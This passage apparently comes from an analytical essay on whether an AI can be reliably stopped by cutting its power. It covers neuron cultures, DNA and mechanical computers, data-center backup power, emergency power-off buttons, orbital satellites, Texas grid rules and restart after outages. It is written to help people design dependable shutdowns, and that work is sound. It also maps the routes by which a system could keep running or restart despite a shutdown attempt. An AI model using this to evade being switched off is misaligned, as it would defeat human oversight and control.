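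Neurons deprived of oxygen stop firing long before they die. When a human brain loses its blood supply, its electrical activity fades within about half a minute, and lasting damage begins after several minutes. In stroke research, cultured neurons usually have to be deprived of both oxygen and glucose for an hour or more before many of them die.

As the liquid cools from body temperature to room temperature, the neurons fire less, but they also use less energy and can survive longer. Surgeons use the same effect when they chill patients so that the brain can go without blood for about half an hour.

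| What ends | What happens | Rough timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity to the electrodes and software | No input or output | Seconds at most |
| Heating | Firing slows | Minutes to hours |
| Oxygen supply | Firing stops, then cells die | Minutes to hours |
| Control of carbon dioxide | The liquid becomes too alkaline | Hours |
| Fresh nutrients | Cells starve | Days |

Long-term memories in a brain can survive a period without firing because they depend on the structure of its synapses. Patients whose brain activity stops while they are cooled for surgery usually wake up with their memories. A culture might keep what it had learned in the same way, but DishBrain's cultures had trouble keeping it from one day to the next even with full life support. The software that interprets the spikes would survive on a disk, but it would need retraining if the surviving neurons responded differently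 after an outage.

Operators can shut down the cells themselves by cutting off their oxygen, nutrients or warmth, but this is slower than cutting the electricity and destroys cells that took months to grow (about 90 days for Zhou and colleagues' neurons). Operators therefore have a strong reason to give the life support its own backup power. If the electrodes and software share that supply, the AI also keeps running when the main power is cut.

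Killing the cells also raises an ethical question. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue in *Playing Brains* that DishBrain's design may risk creating artificial suffering, and people might hesitate to kill human tissue that could feel. A separate switch for the electrodes and software would avoid most of this problem, because it would cut the AI off within seconds and leave the neurons alive.

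## Computing with molecules and mechanical parts

A culture of neurons can keep firing after a power cut, but only while it has glucose, oxygen and warmth. Some computers made of DNA or moving parts need no energy supply while they run, because their makers store the energy in them beforehand. Premise 3 assumes that energy reaches the hardware through points people can find and shut off, but these computers have no such points.

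### How one strand of DNA replaces another

A strand of DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases and written A, T, C and G. A pairs with T and C pairs with G, so two strands stick together wherever their bases match. Researchers can have strands made with almost any sequence, so they can choose which ones will bind to each other.

Most DNA computers use a reaction called *strand displacement*, which Takiguchi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Harnessing DNA computing and nanopore decoding for practical applications*:

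1. Researchers prepare a long strand with a shorter one, the output, bound to most of it. A few bases of the long strand stay bare, and this bare stretch is the toehold.
2. An input strand that matches the whole long strand drifts by and binds to the toehold.
3. The input then pairs with more and more of the long strand and pushes the output off. The boundary between the two moves back and forth at random, one base at a time.
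4. When the boundary reaches the far end, the output floats away. It can then be the input to another reaction.

More of the long strand's bases are paired at the end of the reaction than at the start. This state is more stable, and the difference in energy drives the reaction. The prepared strands store that energy before the reaction begins, as a set mousetrap stores energy in its spring.

A neural network also needs weights. *Environment-adaptive molecular neural networks enabled by heterogeneous threshold DNA neuron* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each input strand is either present or absent, and the concentration of a "weight-tuning" molecule sets that input's weight. If the liquid contains 30 units of the molecule, the input can release about 30 units of output. Other reactions turn the outputs from all the inputs into the same strand, so the concentration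 of that strand is the weighted sum.

To set a threshold, researchers add molecules with a longer toehold, which bind the signal first and keep it, so only the excess passes on. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Accelerating DNA computing via freeze-thaw cycling*. Their circuit initially produced an output when either of two inputs was present. After they added 40 nanomolar of threshold molecules (about 24 trillion per milliliter), it needed both inputs and took 16 hours instead of 4.

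Many circuits also contain fuel strands. A fuel strand frees an input that has already released one output so that it can release another, which restores a weak signal. Like the other strands, the fuel goes in before the computation starts, and it holds very little energy. Suppose a milliliter of liquid contains 200 kinds of strand at 50 nanomolar each, and each strand releases about 10⁻¹⁹ joules when it reacts. The total is 0.6 millijoules, less than a ten-millionth of the energy in an AA battery.

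### From a map of seven cities to networks that learn

The American computer scientist Leonard Adleman first computed with DNA in 1994. He looked for a route that visited each of seven cities exactly once, using only one-way roads. Each city was a strand of 20 bases, and each road was a strand that matched half of one city's strand and half of the next one's. When he mixed them, the strands joined into many different routes at once. He spent about a week in the laboratory filtering out the wrong ones. Because the method tries every route, the amount of DNA it needs grows exponentially with the number of cities. The computer scientist Juris Hartmanis calculated that 200 cities would take more DNA than the Earth weighs.

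In 2011 Lulu Qian, Erik Winfree and Jehoshua Bruck at Caltech built the first neural network based on DNA strand displacement. According to Foresight Institute's *A four artificial neuron network from 112 DNA strands*, it played a game in which it had to identify one of four scientists. Players added strands that stood for answers to yes-or-no questions, and the color of the glowing liquid showed the result. The network had 12 weights, according to *Communicating Smartly in Molecular Communication Environments* (2025). Another Caltech circuit from 2011 used 130 strands to calculate square roots of numbers up to 15. Johnson reports in *DNA-based calculator* that one answer could take ten hours.

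Later networks handled larger patterns. In 2018 Kevin Cherry and Qian built one that recognized the handwritten digits 1 to 9 on a 10-by-10 grid, using 20 strands to represent the dark pixels of each digit. Cherry (2024) reports in *Molecular Pattern Recognition and Supervised Learning in DNA-Based Neural Networks* that it could still recognize digits with up to 30 of the 100 pixels wrong. *Lipid vesicle-based molecular robots* describes another network that sorted 144-pixel patterns into 32 categories.

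For Cherry and Qian's earlier digit-recognition network, an electronic computer calculated the weights before anyone mixed the DNA strands. In *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks*, Cherry and Qian (2025) carried out the training in the test tube. The weight molecules start out blocked. Researchers add the strands for an example digit along with a strand for its label, and each pairing of a pixel with the label releases an activator. The activators later unblock the matching weights, so the network's memory consists of molecular concentrations. The same set of molecules could learn different sets of digits, depending on the examples.

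This network used over a thousand kinds of DNA strand, according to Caltech's *DNA-Based Neural Network Learns from Examples to Solve Problems*. *A Profile in Courage*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the number at about 1,200 and the accuracy at 53% to 81%, depending on the digit. Caltech's example is a choice between 0 and 1. If all the tests were choices between two digits, the lowest score would be barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The memory lasted for at least several days, or months in a freezer.

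Nobody can reset the network after use, which seriously limits its learning. These molecules only switch from blocked to unblocked, whereas backpropagation makes many small corrections in both directions. Huang and Noh (2025), in *DNA Circuits That Learn*, suggest that the same tube could be retrained with new examples, but call present circuits "use-once". They add that strands reacting with the wrong partners are a bigger problem in larger networks.

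### Recharging with heat or fresh chemicals

Tianqi Song and Qian made a different set of circuits reusable. Caltech's *Heat-Rechargeable Design Powers Nanoscale Molecular Machines* (2025) explains that they designed strands that fold up on themselves. After heating and cooling, the strands refold before they can bind to their most stable partners, which resets the circuit for the next input. According to *Tiny nanoscale machines are made from DNA and 'reboot' with heat*, circuits with more than 200 kinds of strand recharged within minutes and ran at least 16 times in a row. Song and Qian used the method for a neural network and a logic circuit.

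Heat is much harder to cut off than electricity, and Qian points out that it is everywhere. But these circuits recharge only when the temperature rises far enough to break the bonds between strands and then falls again, and changes in the weather are rarely large enough to do this with DNA of this length. Each run also leaves its old input strands in the liquid, so some waste still accumulates.

Other chemical computers need a constant supply of fresh chemicals. In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture produces waves of color that spread across a dish and cancel out where they meet. Researchers guide the waves through channels so that the collisions perform logic. The waves exist only while the reaction is consuming chemicals. Fischer and colleagues explain that if fresh chemicals stop arriving, the mixture settles into equilibrium and loses its state. Premise 2 applies to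 this kind of computer much as it does to an electronic chip, with a pump or a bottle in place of the power line.

### The example model in DNA

Each weight needs at least one kind of strand of its own, so a network with 1,200 kinds of strand can have at most 1,200 weights. The example model has over 800 million times as many weights. A milliliter of liquid may contain 30 trillion copies of each strand, but these don't add weights because all copies of a strand represent the same one.

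A trillion kinds of strand would not fit in one tube either. At 50 nanomolar each, there would be about 900 DNA strands for every water molecule the tube normally holds. Their sequences would also be hard to tell apart. Only about 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 bases exist, so strands of that length would use nearly all of them, and many would differ by a single base. Longer strands would allow more sequences but take up more room.

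Engineers would have to divide the network among many tubes and move signals between them. *Communicating Smartly in Molecular Communication Environments* estimates how many weights a substrate can use per second in a given volume. For the 2011 network, the figure is 0.00042 weights per second per cubic millimeter. The example model uses 2.5 trillion weights a second, so at that rate it would need 6 million cubic meters of liquid, or about 2,400 Olympic swimming pools.

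It would still be far too slow. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues' network for recognizing eight digits took about 36 hours at 25 °C. If each of the example model's 100 or so layers took that long, one token would take five months. The team cut the time to under 20 minutes by repeatedly freezing the liquid at -196 °C and thawing it, which squeezes the strands together in the gaps between ice crystals. At that speed, one token would take about 33 hours, compared with 20 milliseconds for the example model. The faster method also needs liquid nitrogen and a warm bath, so it would again depend on an outside supply.

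### Springs, beams and valves

In a mechanical network, the input is a push or pull on one side of a structure, and the output is how far another side moves. The stiffness of each beam acts as a weight, and buckling provides the nonlinear step. A bent strip that can rest in either of two positions, like the lid of a jam jar, can store one bit. The energy comes from the load, so a bridge built this way could, in principle, respond to the weight of a truck without any other power supply.

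Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, built a lattice of 21 beams in 2022 and trained it to change shape in chosen ways when pushed. Electric actuators set the stiffness of each beam, so the lattice needed power to keep its weights. A lattice with beams of fixed thickness would keep its weights without power but would be hard to retrain. Fischer and colleagues note that repeated snapping also wears out the parts and changes the weights, and that the signal fades as it moves through the material, which limits the number of layers.

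Fluid networks use pressure instead of force, with channels as the weights. Precision is a problem because the resistance of a round channel depends on the fourth power of its width, so a channel that is 5% too wide lets through about 22% more liquid.

The Octobot, a soft robot from 2016, has no electronics. Its fuel is hydrogen peroxide, which turns into water and oxygen gas when it touches platinum. The gas inflates some of the arms, and a small network of valves and channels switches the flow back and forth between two groups. A milliliter of fuel keeps it moving for about four to eight minutes. Fischer and colleagues describe more capable robots in which logic powered by compressed air controlled walking and steered around obstacles. Controlling a few limbs takes a handful of logic elements, whereas a language model needs billions of operations for every token.

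### Rod logic

Mechanical computing is slow partly because the parts are large. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, the engineer Eric Drexler worked out how it might perform with parts made of a few thousand atoms. In his design, stiff rods about a nanometer wide slide back and forth in channels, and each rod's position stands for 0 or 1. Where two rods cross, a small knob on the first either blocks the second or lets it pass, depending on the first rod's position. Any logic circuit can be built by combining these crossings.

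Drexler calculated that a processor with a million of these crossings would fit in a cube 400 nanometers wide, run at a billion cycles a second and draw about 60 billionths of a watt. He expected such computers to perform about 10¹⁶ instructions per joule. These figures come from a design study, and nobody has built such a processor or knows how to assemble its parts. In 2018 Ralph Merkle and colleagues published a simpler design that uses only links and rotary joints, but it is also theoretical at this scale. The mechanical logic gates that laboratories have built are much larger, such as the flat lattices of snapping units that Fischer and colleagues describe. DNA circuits have parts of the right size, but the parts drift in liquid and meet by chance.

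### Machines that carry their own energy

A computer that carries its own energy has no power cable to cut. Premise 2 still holds, because the hardware stops when the stored energy runs out, but people who want to stop it sooner have to reach the machine itself. This matters more the longer the machine could run a useful computation on the energy it can carry. The table uses Fischer and colleagues' estimates of energy per operation, except for rod logic, where it counts one of Drexler's instructions as one operation.

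| Substrate | Energy per operation (joules) | Power for the example model's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.5 microwatts to 0.5 milliwatts |
| Rod logic (design only) | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.5 milliwatts |
| Mechanical structures | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ | 5 kilowatts to 5 megawatts |
| Fluids in channels | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | 5 megawatts to 5 gigawatts |

Existing mechanical systems use far too much energy to carry their own supply. A one-tonne weight falling ten meters releases 98 kilojoules, which would run the example model's arithmetic for 20 seconds at best. An AI built on such a system would therefore need a constantly running motor or pump, and people could cut its power. A DNA system uses so little energy that it could easily carry enough, but each step takes hours or days. Only rod logic would be both fast and energy-efficient. A wound spring holding one joule could power the arithmetic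 for about half an hour, although the model would also need somewhere to store its terabyte of weights.

A DNA network would also be easier to copy than a culture of neurons, which matters for premise 5. If a computer calculated its weights, a list of sequences and concentrations describes the whole network, and any laboratory could order the same DNA again. The memories learned by Cherry and Qian's network would be harder to copy because a laboratory would first have to measure them.

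People could stop any of these machines without cutting electrical power. They could drain the Octobot's fuel, jam a mechanism or let its spring unwind. Heat halts a DNA circuit by separating its strands, though Song and Qian's circuits would be ready to run again once they cooled. Xiong and colleagues' neurons stopped responding when the liquid became alkaline and started again when it became acidic. Enzymes that break down DNA are common in living things and would destroy the strands permanently.

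Spilling a DNA computer into water would practically stop it, because its strands have to meet to react. Pouring a milliliter of it into ten liters of water dilutes it ten thousand times, so a reaction that took 20 hours would take more than 20 years.

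## Cutting the power to a data center

Unlike a tube of DNA, the data centers that run nearly all of today's AI have power cables. Electricity reaches them through equipment that people own, maintain and know how to switch off, so Premise 3, that the supply passes through points people can find and shut, should be most likely to hold here. But data centers have many power connections, and the servers are designed to keep running if any one of them is cut.

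### From the grid to the chip

High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity to a large data center, where transformers in a substation lower the voltage. The current then passes through switchgear, a set of large breakers and switches that connect the building either to the grid or to its own generators. It next reaches the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over from the grid when the incoming voltage fails or leaves its normal range. Distribution units split the UPS's output among rows of racks, and a power supply inside each server converts it to the low-voltage direct current that the accelerators need.

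Somebody can break the circuit at every stage, but the effect differs a great deal.

| Point | Who controls it | What opening it cuts off | How long the chips keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid breakers at the substation | Usually the electricity company, from a control room | Grid power to the whole site | Until the backup supply runs out |
| Main switchgear | Data center operator | Grid and generator power to a building or part of one | Minutes, on batteries |
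| UPS output | Data center operator | A large block of servers | Milliseconds |
| Distribution unit | Data center operator | A few rows of racks | Milliseconds, unless the racks have a second feed |
| Server power cord | Operator, or a tenant who owns the server | One server | Milliseconds, unless the server has a second cord |

Cutting power closer to the chips works faster but requires many more cutoffs. In its *Incident Review*, NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, puts a typical central UPS at 2 to 5 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt site would need 20 to 50 of them. Other sites put a UPS of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each rack, so 100 megawatts would require at least 25,000.

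The second feeds in the table are common. Many servers have two power supplies, each with its own chain of equipment going back to the switchgear, so a technician can repair one chain while the other carries the load. Switching off a single distribution unit in such a building may not shut down any servers.

### Why the servers outlast the grid connection

When the grid breakers open, the backup supply starts automatically. Most UPS systems store energy in batteries. According to NERC, the batteries need to last only through a brief disturbance or, in a full outage, until a generator starts. A rotary UPS instead uses a heavy flywheel, which keeps turning long enough for a diesel engine to start and take over.

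The best evidence that data centers can switch to backup power on a large scale comes from an accident. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Dominion Energy's Virginia service area. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, so the local grid went through six faults in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of data center load. The data centers' own controls had moved them to backup power, and NERC found that no utility equipment had disconnected any of the load.

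Many of those controls count voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, they typically switch the site to backup power and keep it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours. That is more than the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center.

A similar but larger event occurred on July 22, 2026, when PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, lost about 3,800 megawatts of load after a single line failed in Northern Virginia. The voltage rose when the first data centers disconnected, and the high voltage caused a second group to disconnect.

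Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the site "keeps computing without dropping a transaction" and that its operators count the transfer as a success. NERC and PJM measured the load on the grid, not the work the servers were doing, so the two events don't prove that every machine stayed on. They do show that a whole region's data centers can stop drawing power from the grid and keep computing.

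The 2024 and 2026 losses also show that cutting off many sites at once is risky. When a large load suddenly disconnects, frequency and voltage rise on the rest of the grid, which can damage equipment or set off further disturbances. Operators coped both times. In 2024 the frequency settled in about four minutes, and in 2026 PJM brought the balance between supply and demand back within limits after nine. Those losses were unplanned, whereas a government that wanted to disconnect a region's data centers could do it in stages. NERC advises the same care when reconnecting them.

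Regulators now want data centers to stay connected through brief faults. Texas's utility commission voted unanimously for such rules in July 2026 (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). In the same month, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to write mandatory standards, and PJM expects the part about riding through faults to come in 2027. These rules should prevent a repeat of the Virginia events, but they don't restrict backup power, so the batteries and generators would still take over if somebody deliberately opened the grid breakers and left them open.

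### A timeline for one site

Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts. Its batteries last five minutes at full load, its generators take over within one minute, and its tanks hold enough diesel for 48 hours. These figures are hypothetical, and real sites vary widely. The table shows what happens after the electricity company opens the grid breakers, depending on what people have already done to the backup supply.

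| Time since grid disconnection | Backup left alone | Generators already blocked | Generators blocked and every UPS output opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | Batteries supply the servers | Batteries supply the servers | The last chips stop |
| 1 minute | Generators supply the servers | Batteries supply the servers | Stopped |
| 5 minutes | Generators supply the servers | The last chips stop | Stopped |
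| 48 hours | The last chips stop, unless more fuel arrives | Stopped | Stopped |

Cutting the power to a data center stops the computation in a fiftieth of a second, five minutes or two days, depending only on equipment that the electricity company doesn't control. In the second case, a site with rotary UPS systems would stop in seconds rather than five minutes.

Opening the UPS outputs is the fastest option on paper but may not be in practice. One person who needed two minutes to reach and open each of 20 to 50 outputs would take 40 to 100 minutes. Blocking the generators and letting the batteries run down would be quicker, provided the generators share a control system that can hold them all off.

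The five-minute runtime also applies only at full load. A 2-megawatt UPS with five minutes of stored energy holds about 170 kilowatt-hours. The eight H200s that could run the example model draw 5.6 kilowatts, so that energy would last them about 30 hours if nothing else used it. The UPS's own losses would shorten this. People shutting down a site would have to check that the servers had stopped, not assume so after five minutes.

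To keep running after its power is cut, a data center needs backup power for its cooling as well as its servers. If the pumps and fans stop while the servers keep working, the chips heat up and, in most servers, slow down or shut off to prevent damage.

Refueling is where the site becomes dependent on the outside world again. A diesel generator gets about 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a liter of fuel, so the site burns 25,000 liters an hour:

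100,000 kilowatts ÷ 4 kilowatt-hours per liter = 25,000 liters per hour

The data center's tanks hold 1.2 million liters of fuel, enough for about two days. After that it needs about 20 road tankers a day, each carrying 30,000 liters, and the police could stop them at the gate. Whether a two-day delay is acceptable depends on what the AI is doing during that time.

### The emergency button

Firefighters faced the problem of backup power before it became a concern for AI safety. When they shut off a building's main power, they can safely spray water in most of the building, but EC&M's *Exploring Requirements for Information Technology Equipment* (2006) explains that the computer room stays live because the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) is still feeding it. Emergency power-off, usually a button near the exit, was introduced to solve this problem.

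The requirement comes from Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a set of model rules that American states and cities adopt as law. The article calls for a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room, or in a marked zone of it, along with the room's dedicated cooling. EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* (2012) describes the usual arrangement, in which the button opens one or more breakers that supply the room. A properly installed button cuts the room off from the grid, the generators and the batteries together, which is what people imagine when they talk about unplugging an AI.

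Many data centers don't have an emergency power-off button. The National Electrical Code requires one only where the designer uses Article 645's relaxed wiring rules, which are mainly useful for cables under a raised floor. A designer who follows the ordinary wiring rules can leave the button out. In *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, a building official who posts as jar546 says that the 2026 draft moved the relevant text but kept this option. He admits that he required the button for years without realizing it was optional, and that no designer ever corrected him.

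IT managers dread emergency power-off buttons as single points of failure, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You*, because one careless push can halt a business and corrupt its data. Some sites put a breakaway lock over the button.

The code also makes an exception for "critical operations data systems." EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* (2018) quotes the definition, which covers equipment that must run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security "or business continuity." Business continuity could include almost any commercial AI service. A site that uses the exception needs fire detection and suppression, suitable cables, an approved procedure for removing power, and qualified staff available at all times to explain that procedure to emergency crews. The site can still be shut down, but only by people who know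 how and are willing to help, which moves the problem from premise 3 to premise 6.

Even where the button exists, it covers only one room or zone, and a large campus may have dozens of rooms. Someone also has to go and push it, which is slow, but unlike a remote command, a simple wired button doesn't depend on the computers it is meant to stop.

### Sites that make their own electricity

Some data centers will not need the grid. In Armstrong County, Texas, the developer Crusoe has been planning AI data centers beside a wind farm, one of them with Google. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* reports that the wider site includes 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines under construction. Grid operators cannot cut power to computers that run only on those turbines.

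The turbines still need gas, which normally arrives by pipeline. A pipeline company can close a valve, and the turbines will stop once they have used the gas left in the pipe and any fuel stored on site. Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, depend on the same pipeline. They come in modules of a few hundred kilowatts, so shutting one down makes little difference to a large site.

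A nuclear reactor is easy to stop. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, and the plant stops generating electricity, although the core goes on giving off heat. Cutting off the reactor's fuel supply would be useless, because a typical American plant refuels only every 18 to 24 months. Licensed operators are on duty day and night, and a regulator knows exactly where the reactor is. Amazon and the power company Vistra have applied to build a data center campus next to the Comanche Peak nuclear plant near Fort Worth, according to Construction Dive. Small reactors meant for data centers are further off. Google and the reactor developer Kairos Power announced in 2024 that they aimed to have their first one running by 2030.

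All these supplies pass through points that people can find, so premise 3 still holds, but who has access to those points varies. With a grid connection, an outside company can at least cut the main supply without entering the site. With on-site generation, the owner may control both the main supply and the backup, so outsiders would have to shut off the gas or enter the site.

### Data centers in orbit

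A satellite has no fuel line or front gate, and it can run on sunlight. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, and a satellite that orbits along the line between day and night is in the sun almost all the time. About 14 square meters of panels that convert 30% of the light would power the example model's eight H200s. Removing heat is harder than on the ground because there is no air to carry it away. A flat radiator at 27 °C gives off at most about 900 watts per square meter, counting both sides, so the chips would need at least 6 square meters of radiator. One running copy of the example model could therefore fit on a satellite of ordinary size.

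The hardware launched by early 2026 was much more modest. In May 2025 China launched the first 12 satellites of a computing constellation that is led by the research institute Zhejiang Lab and meant mainly to process data in space. In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, and later ran a small language model on it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the example model would need 13 of them.

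Large-scale computing in orbit is still at the planning stage. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million data center satellites, but the filing only keeps that option open. Google said in 2025 that it would launch two test satellites by early 2027. Nobody has shown that computing in orbit can compete on cost with a data center on the ground.

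The operator would normally shut down an orbital computer by radio, leaving the satellite's flight systems on. International radio rules also require that people on the ground be able to turn off a satellite's radio transmitters by remote command. The chips would keep running, but an AI is harmless while it can't send anything. The rule doesn't cover laser links, which some satellites use to communicate with one another.

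Cutting a satellite's power depends on the command link. If the operator refused to send the command, or lost control of the satellite, nobody could go up and open a breaker. Others could shut down its ground stations or, in an extreme case, destroy the satellite, which would scatter debris across a busy orbit. Of all the electronic hardware in this section, satellites give premise 3 the least support.

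### What Texas can disconnect

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) is the closest thing to an existing law on switching off data centers, but its purpose is unrelated to AI safety. Legislators wanted to attract data centers without risking blackouts. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, expected demand to grow by 130 to 150 gigawatts by 2030, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). Peak demand in 2024 was 86 gigawatts.

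The law's connection standards apply to new or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, although the state's utility commission can choose a lower threshold. Owners must tell the electricity company about on-site generators that can cover at least half of their demand but can't send power to the grid. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all its other options, it can have these customers ordered to reduce their load or switch to their own generators.

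Letting a data center choose between cutting its power use and switching to diesel generators makes sense for ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. A site running on diesel takes nothing from the public supply, so the grid gets the same relief either way. But the diesel option does not help anyone trying to stop an AI, because the site can obey the order in full without turning off any chips.

The law also requires the electricity company to have a procedure, and any necessary equipment, for curtailing a large customer's power when ERCOT has to cut off customers to protect the grid. These must be in place before the customer connects at transmission voltage. The requirement covers sites connected after December 31, 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. A voluntary program also pays large sites to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

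The law's rules on data centers that share a connection with a power plant were first tested in July 2026, over Crusoe's site. The wind farm there can produce 265.5 megawatts, while the two planned data centers beside it would use about 525. The developers argued that ERCOT shouldn't be able to cut off both. The commission disagreed and required both to be able to drop their full load within 30 minutes. Construction Dive reports that this includes opening the physical breakers if necessary. Crusoe also objected that such fast shutdowns could break hardware and lose data. White & Case report that the commission treated this as a commercial risk the company had accepted in return for a faster connection.

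That last point may be the most useful precedent for AI safety, since a regulator has now decided that a public emergency outweighs damage to a data center's servers. But the order may also have made such sites harder to stop, because owners who can lose grid power at half an hour's notice have a strong reason to buy more generators. Chris Talley, co-founder of the company GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn that the arrangement now "essentially requires full backup capacity." Construction Dive reports that he later said this meant enough to run off-grid for a meaningful time, and called it an untested assumption. White & Case also think the order could encourage sites that are fully independent of the grid.

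| | Senate Bill 6 and the Crusoe order | What an AI emergency would require |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Too little electricity | Evidence that a particular system is dangerous |
| Sites covered | Mostly large and recently connected | Any site able to run the system |
| Warning | In the Crusoe case, 60 minutes when practicable | Preferably none |
| Backup power | May keep the servers running | Has to stop as well |
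| Reconnection | When the grid has recovered | When people have dealt with the system |

The size threshold leaves out many smaller sites that could run the example model. The model needs one group of eight H200s, and a 75-megawatt site can power thousands of such groups, even after allowing for cooling.

### Safety conditions on grid connections

Some people concerned about AI risk want to go beyond rules like these and make access to the grid depend on safety. A company asking for a very large connection would have to disclose what kinds of AI the site will run, who the main customers are and what backup power it has. It would also have to prove that it can shut the site down. The electricity company would leave the judgment to a qualified authority and wait for its certificate, much as it waits for an electrical inspector before connecting a new house.

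The idea has precedents in cryptocurrency mining. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate rate for miners with at least 50 kilowatts of equipment. It can make them cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. So a utility can treat one kind of computing differently from another, even at very small sites, since 50 kilowatts would run only about nine groups of eight H200s.

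Grid and state authorities are already seeking some of the relevant information. Savalia reports that NERC issued an alert in May 2026 asking grid planners to collect data centers' UPS settings and reconnection times, and that its draft criteria for registering operators start at 20 megawatts. In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of proposed data centers to determine who controls each project and where its power will come from. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) describes the audit as a pause on new connections. It also reports that the commission eased its terms for developers when it adopted its connection standards in September, while the audit was under way, by dropping a non-refundable fee and extending deadlines.

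The proposal's main strength is its timing, because a company needs permission to connect before its site can run anything, and it wants that permission badly enough to answer questions. Afterward, an operator can load a different model in minutes without using more power, so a form that was accurate in March may describe none of the software running in June. Regular audits would help, but then the auditors would be the ones keeping track of what the site runs, and losing the grid connection would only be the penalty for refusing them.

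Private generation is a more serious weakness. Texas has already given developers one reason to build their own turbines, and strict conditions on grid power would give them another. The conditions would therefore have to cover private power plants too, which would make them a licensing system for data centers, enforced partly through electricity. Companies could also move to another country or split their work among sites below the threshold.

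Tripping a breaker can also shut down unrelated systems, such as a hospital's records system on the rack next to a dangerous model, so a regulator would need to know in advance what else would lose power. And equipment that lets officials turn off a data center remotely gives hackers something to attack, a worry that The Indian Express (2026) raises about AI kill switches in general.

The most practical part of the proposal is probably the demand for proof that a shutdown works. Data center operators regularly test whether their servers stay on when the grid fails. A connection agreement could also require them to test a full shutdown by keeping the generators from starting, opening the UPS outputs, and timing how long the last chip takes to stop.

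## What remains after the power is cut, and whether the system can restart

After every chip in a data center has stopped, the AI can still run again if its data has survived and electricity returns. Premise 4 is that a stopped system does not resume unless people restart it. Whether this holds depends partly on how much of the system's state is *volatile*, meaning that it is lost when the power ends, and how much is *non-volatile*. *2D Memory Transistors for Neuromorphic Computing* defines non-volatile memory as memory that needs no steady power to keep its contents. A phone whose battery dies may lose a half-typed message, which is volatile, but it keeps its photos.

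"Off" can therefore mean at least four things.

| Outcome | What survives | What happens when the system runs again |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | Everything, including half-finished calculations | It continues from the same point |
| Restartable from a saved point | The weights and a record of earlier work | It loses or repeats the work since the last save |
| Restartable only from the original weights | The weights as the developer released them | It has no record of what it was doing |
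| Destroyed | No usable weights | Nothing, unless somebody trains a new model |

### What a GPU server loses and keeps

An accelerator's fast memory stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks, so circuits have to refresh it many times a second. When the power is cut, most of the bits are lost within seconds, including the working copy of the weights and the intermediate results for every token in the conversation.

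Losing the intermediate results matters less than their size suggests. For LLaMA-3 8B, a small model from Meta, Patel and Singh calculate 17.2 gigabytes of them for a text of 128,000 tokens. But the model computes all of these results from the text, which takes up only about half a megabyte. If the text is on a disk, the server can process all its tokens in parallel and rebuild what it lost. For the example model, this takes roughly:

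128,000 tokens × 50 billion weights × 2 operations = 12,800 trillion operations

Eight H200s could do that in under a second at full speed, although comparing each token with the earlier ones adds work. Reloading the weights is slower, because a drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second takes almost two and a half minutes to read a terabyte.

An agent's task can survive in the same way. Many agent programs write each message and tool result to disk, so after an outage the program can load this record and continue. However, the record may lack the last step before the outage. If the agent sent a payment but the program lost power before recording it, the agent might pay again after the restart.

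Developers protect training runs with *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of everything needed to continue. A checkpoint contains the weights, the run's position in the training data and usually two running averages for each weight, which the training method uses to decide how far to adjust it. After a power cut, the developer loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. If the system saves one every half hour, that is 15 minutes of work on average.

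Restarting from a checkpoint is routine and often automatic. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days while it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Only three needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest. Most of the interruptions were faults in individual parts while the rest of the site had power, so they don't show that a whole data center would restart itself. But the software that resumes a job after a chip fails can also resume it after an outage.

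Servers can be set to stay off, turn on or go back to their previous state when electricity returns. Once a server is on, its operating system starts a list of programs, and scheduling software assigns unfinished jobs to available machines. If all of this is automatic, premise 4 is false for an ordinary GPU server, because the AI resumes when the power returns.

This is much easier to fix than a hidden generator. Electricians already padlock breakers open while they work on a circuit, and operators could do the same after an emergency shutdown. They could also set the servers to stay off, cancel the unfinished jobs and remove the disks. Many disks are encrypted, and if a person has to supply the key, the server can't load its weights until someone does. Premise 4 is true of a GPU server if someone prepares for it. Deleting the checkpoints and the agent's records would leave only the original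 weights. Destroying the system would also require deleting every copy of the weights, including any at other sites.

### Chips that keep their weights in place

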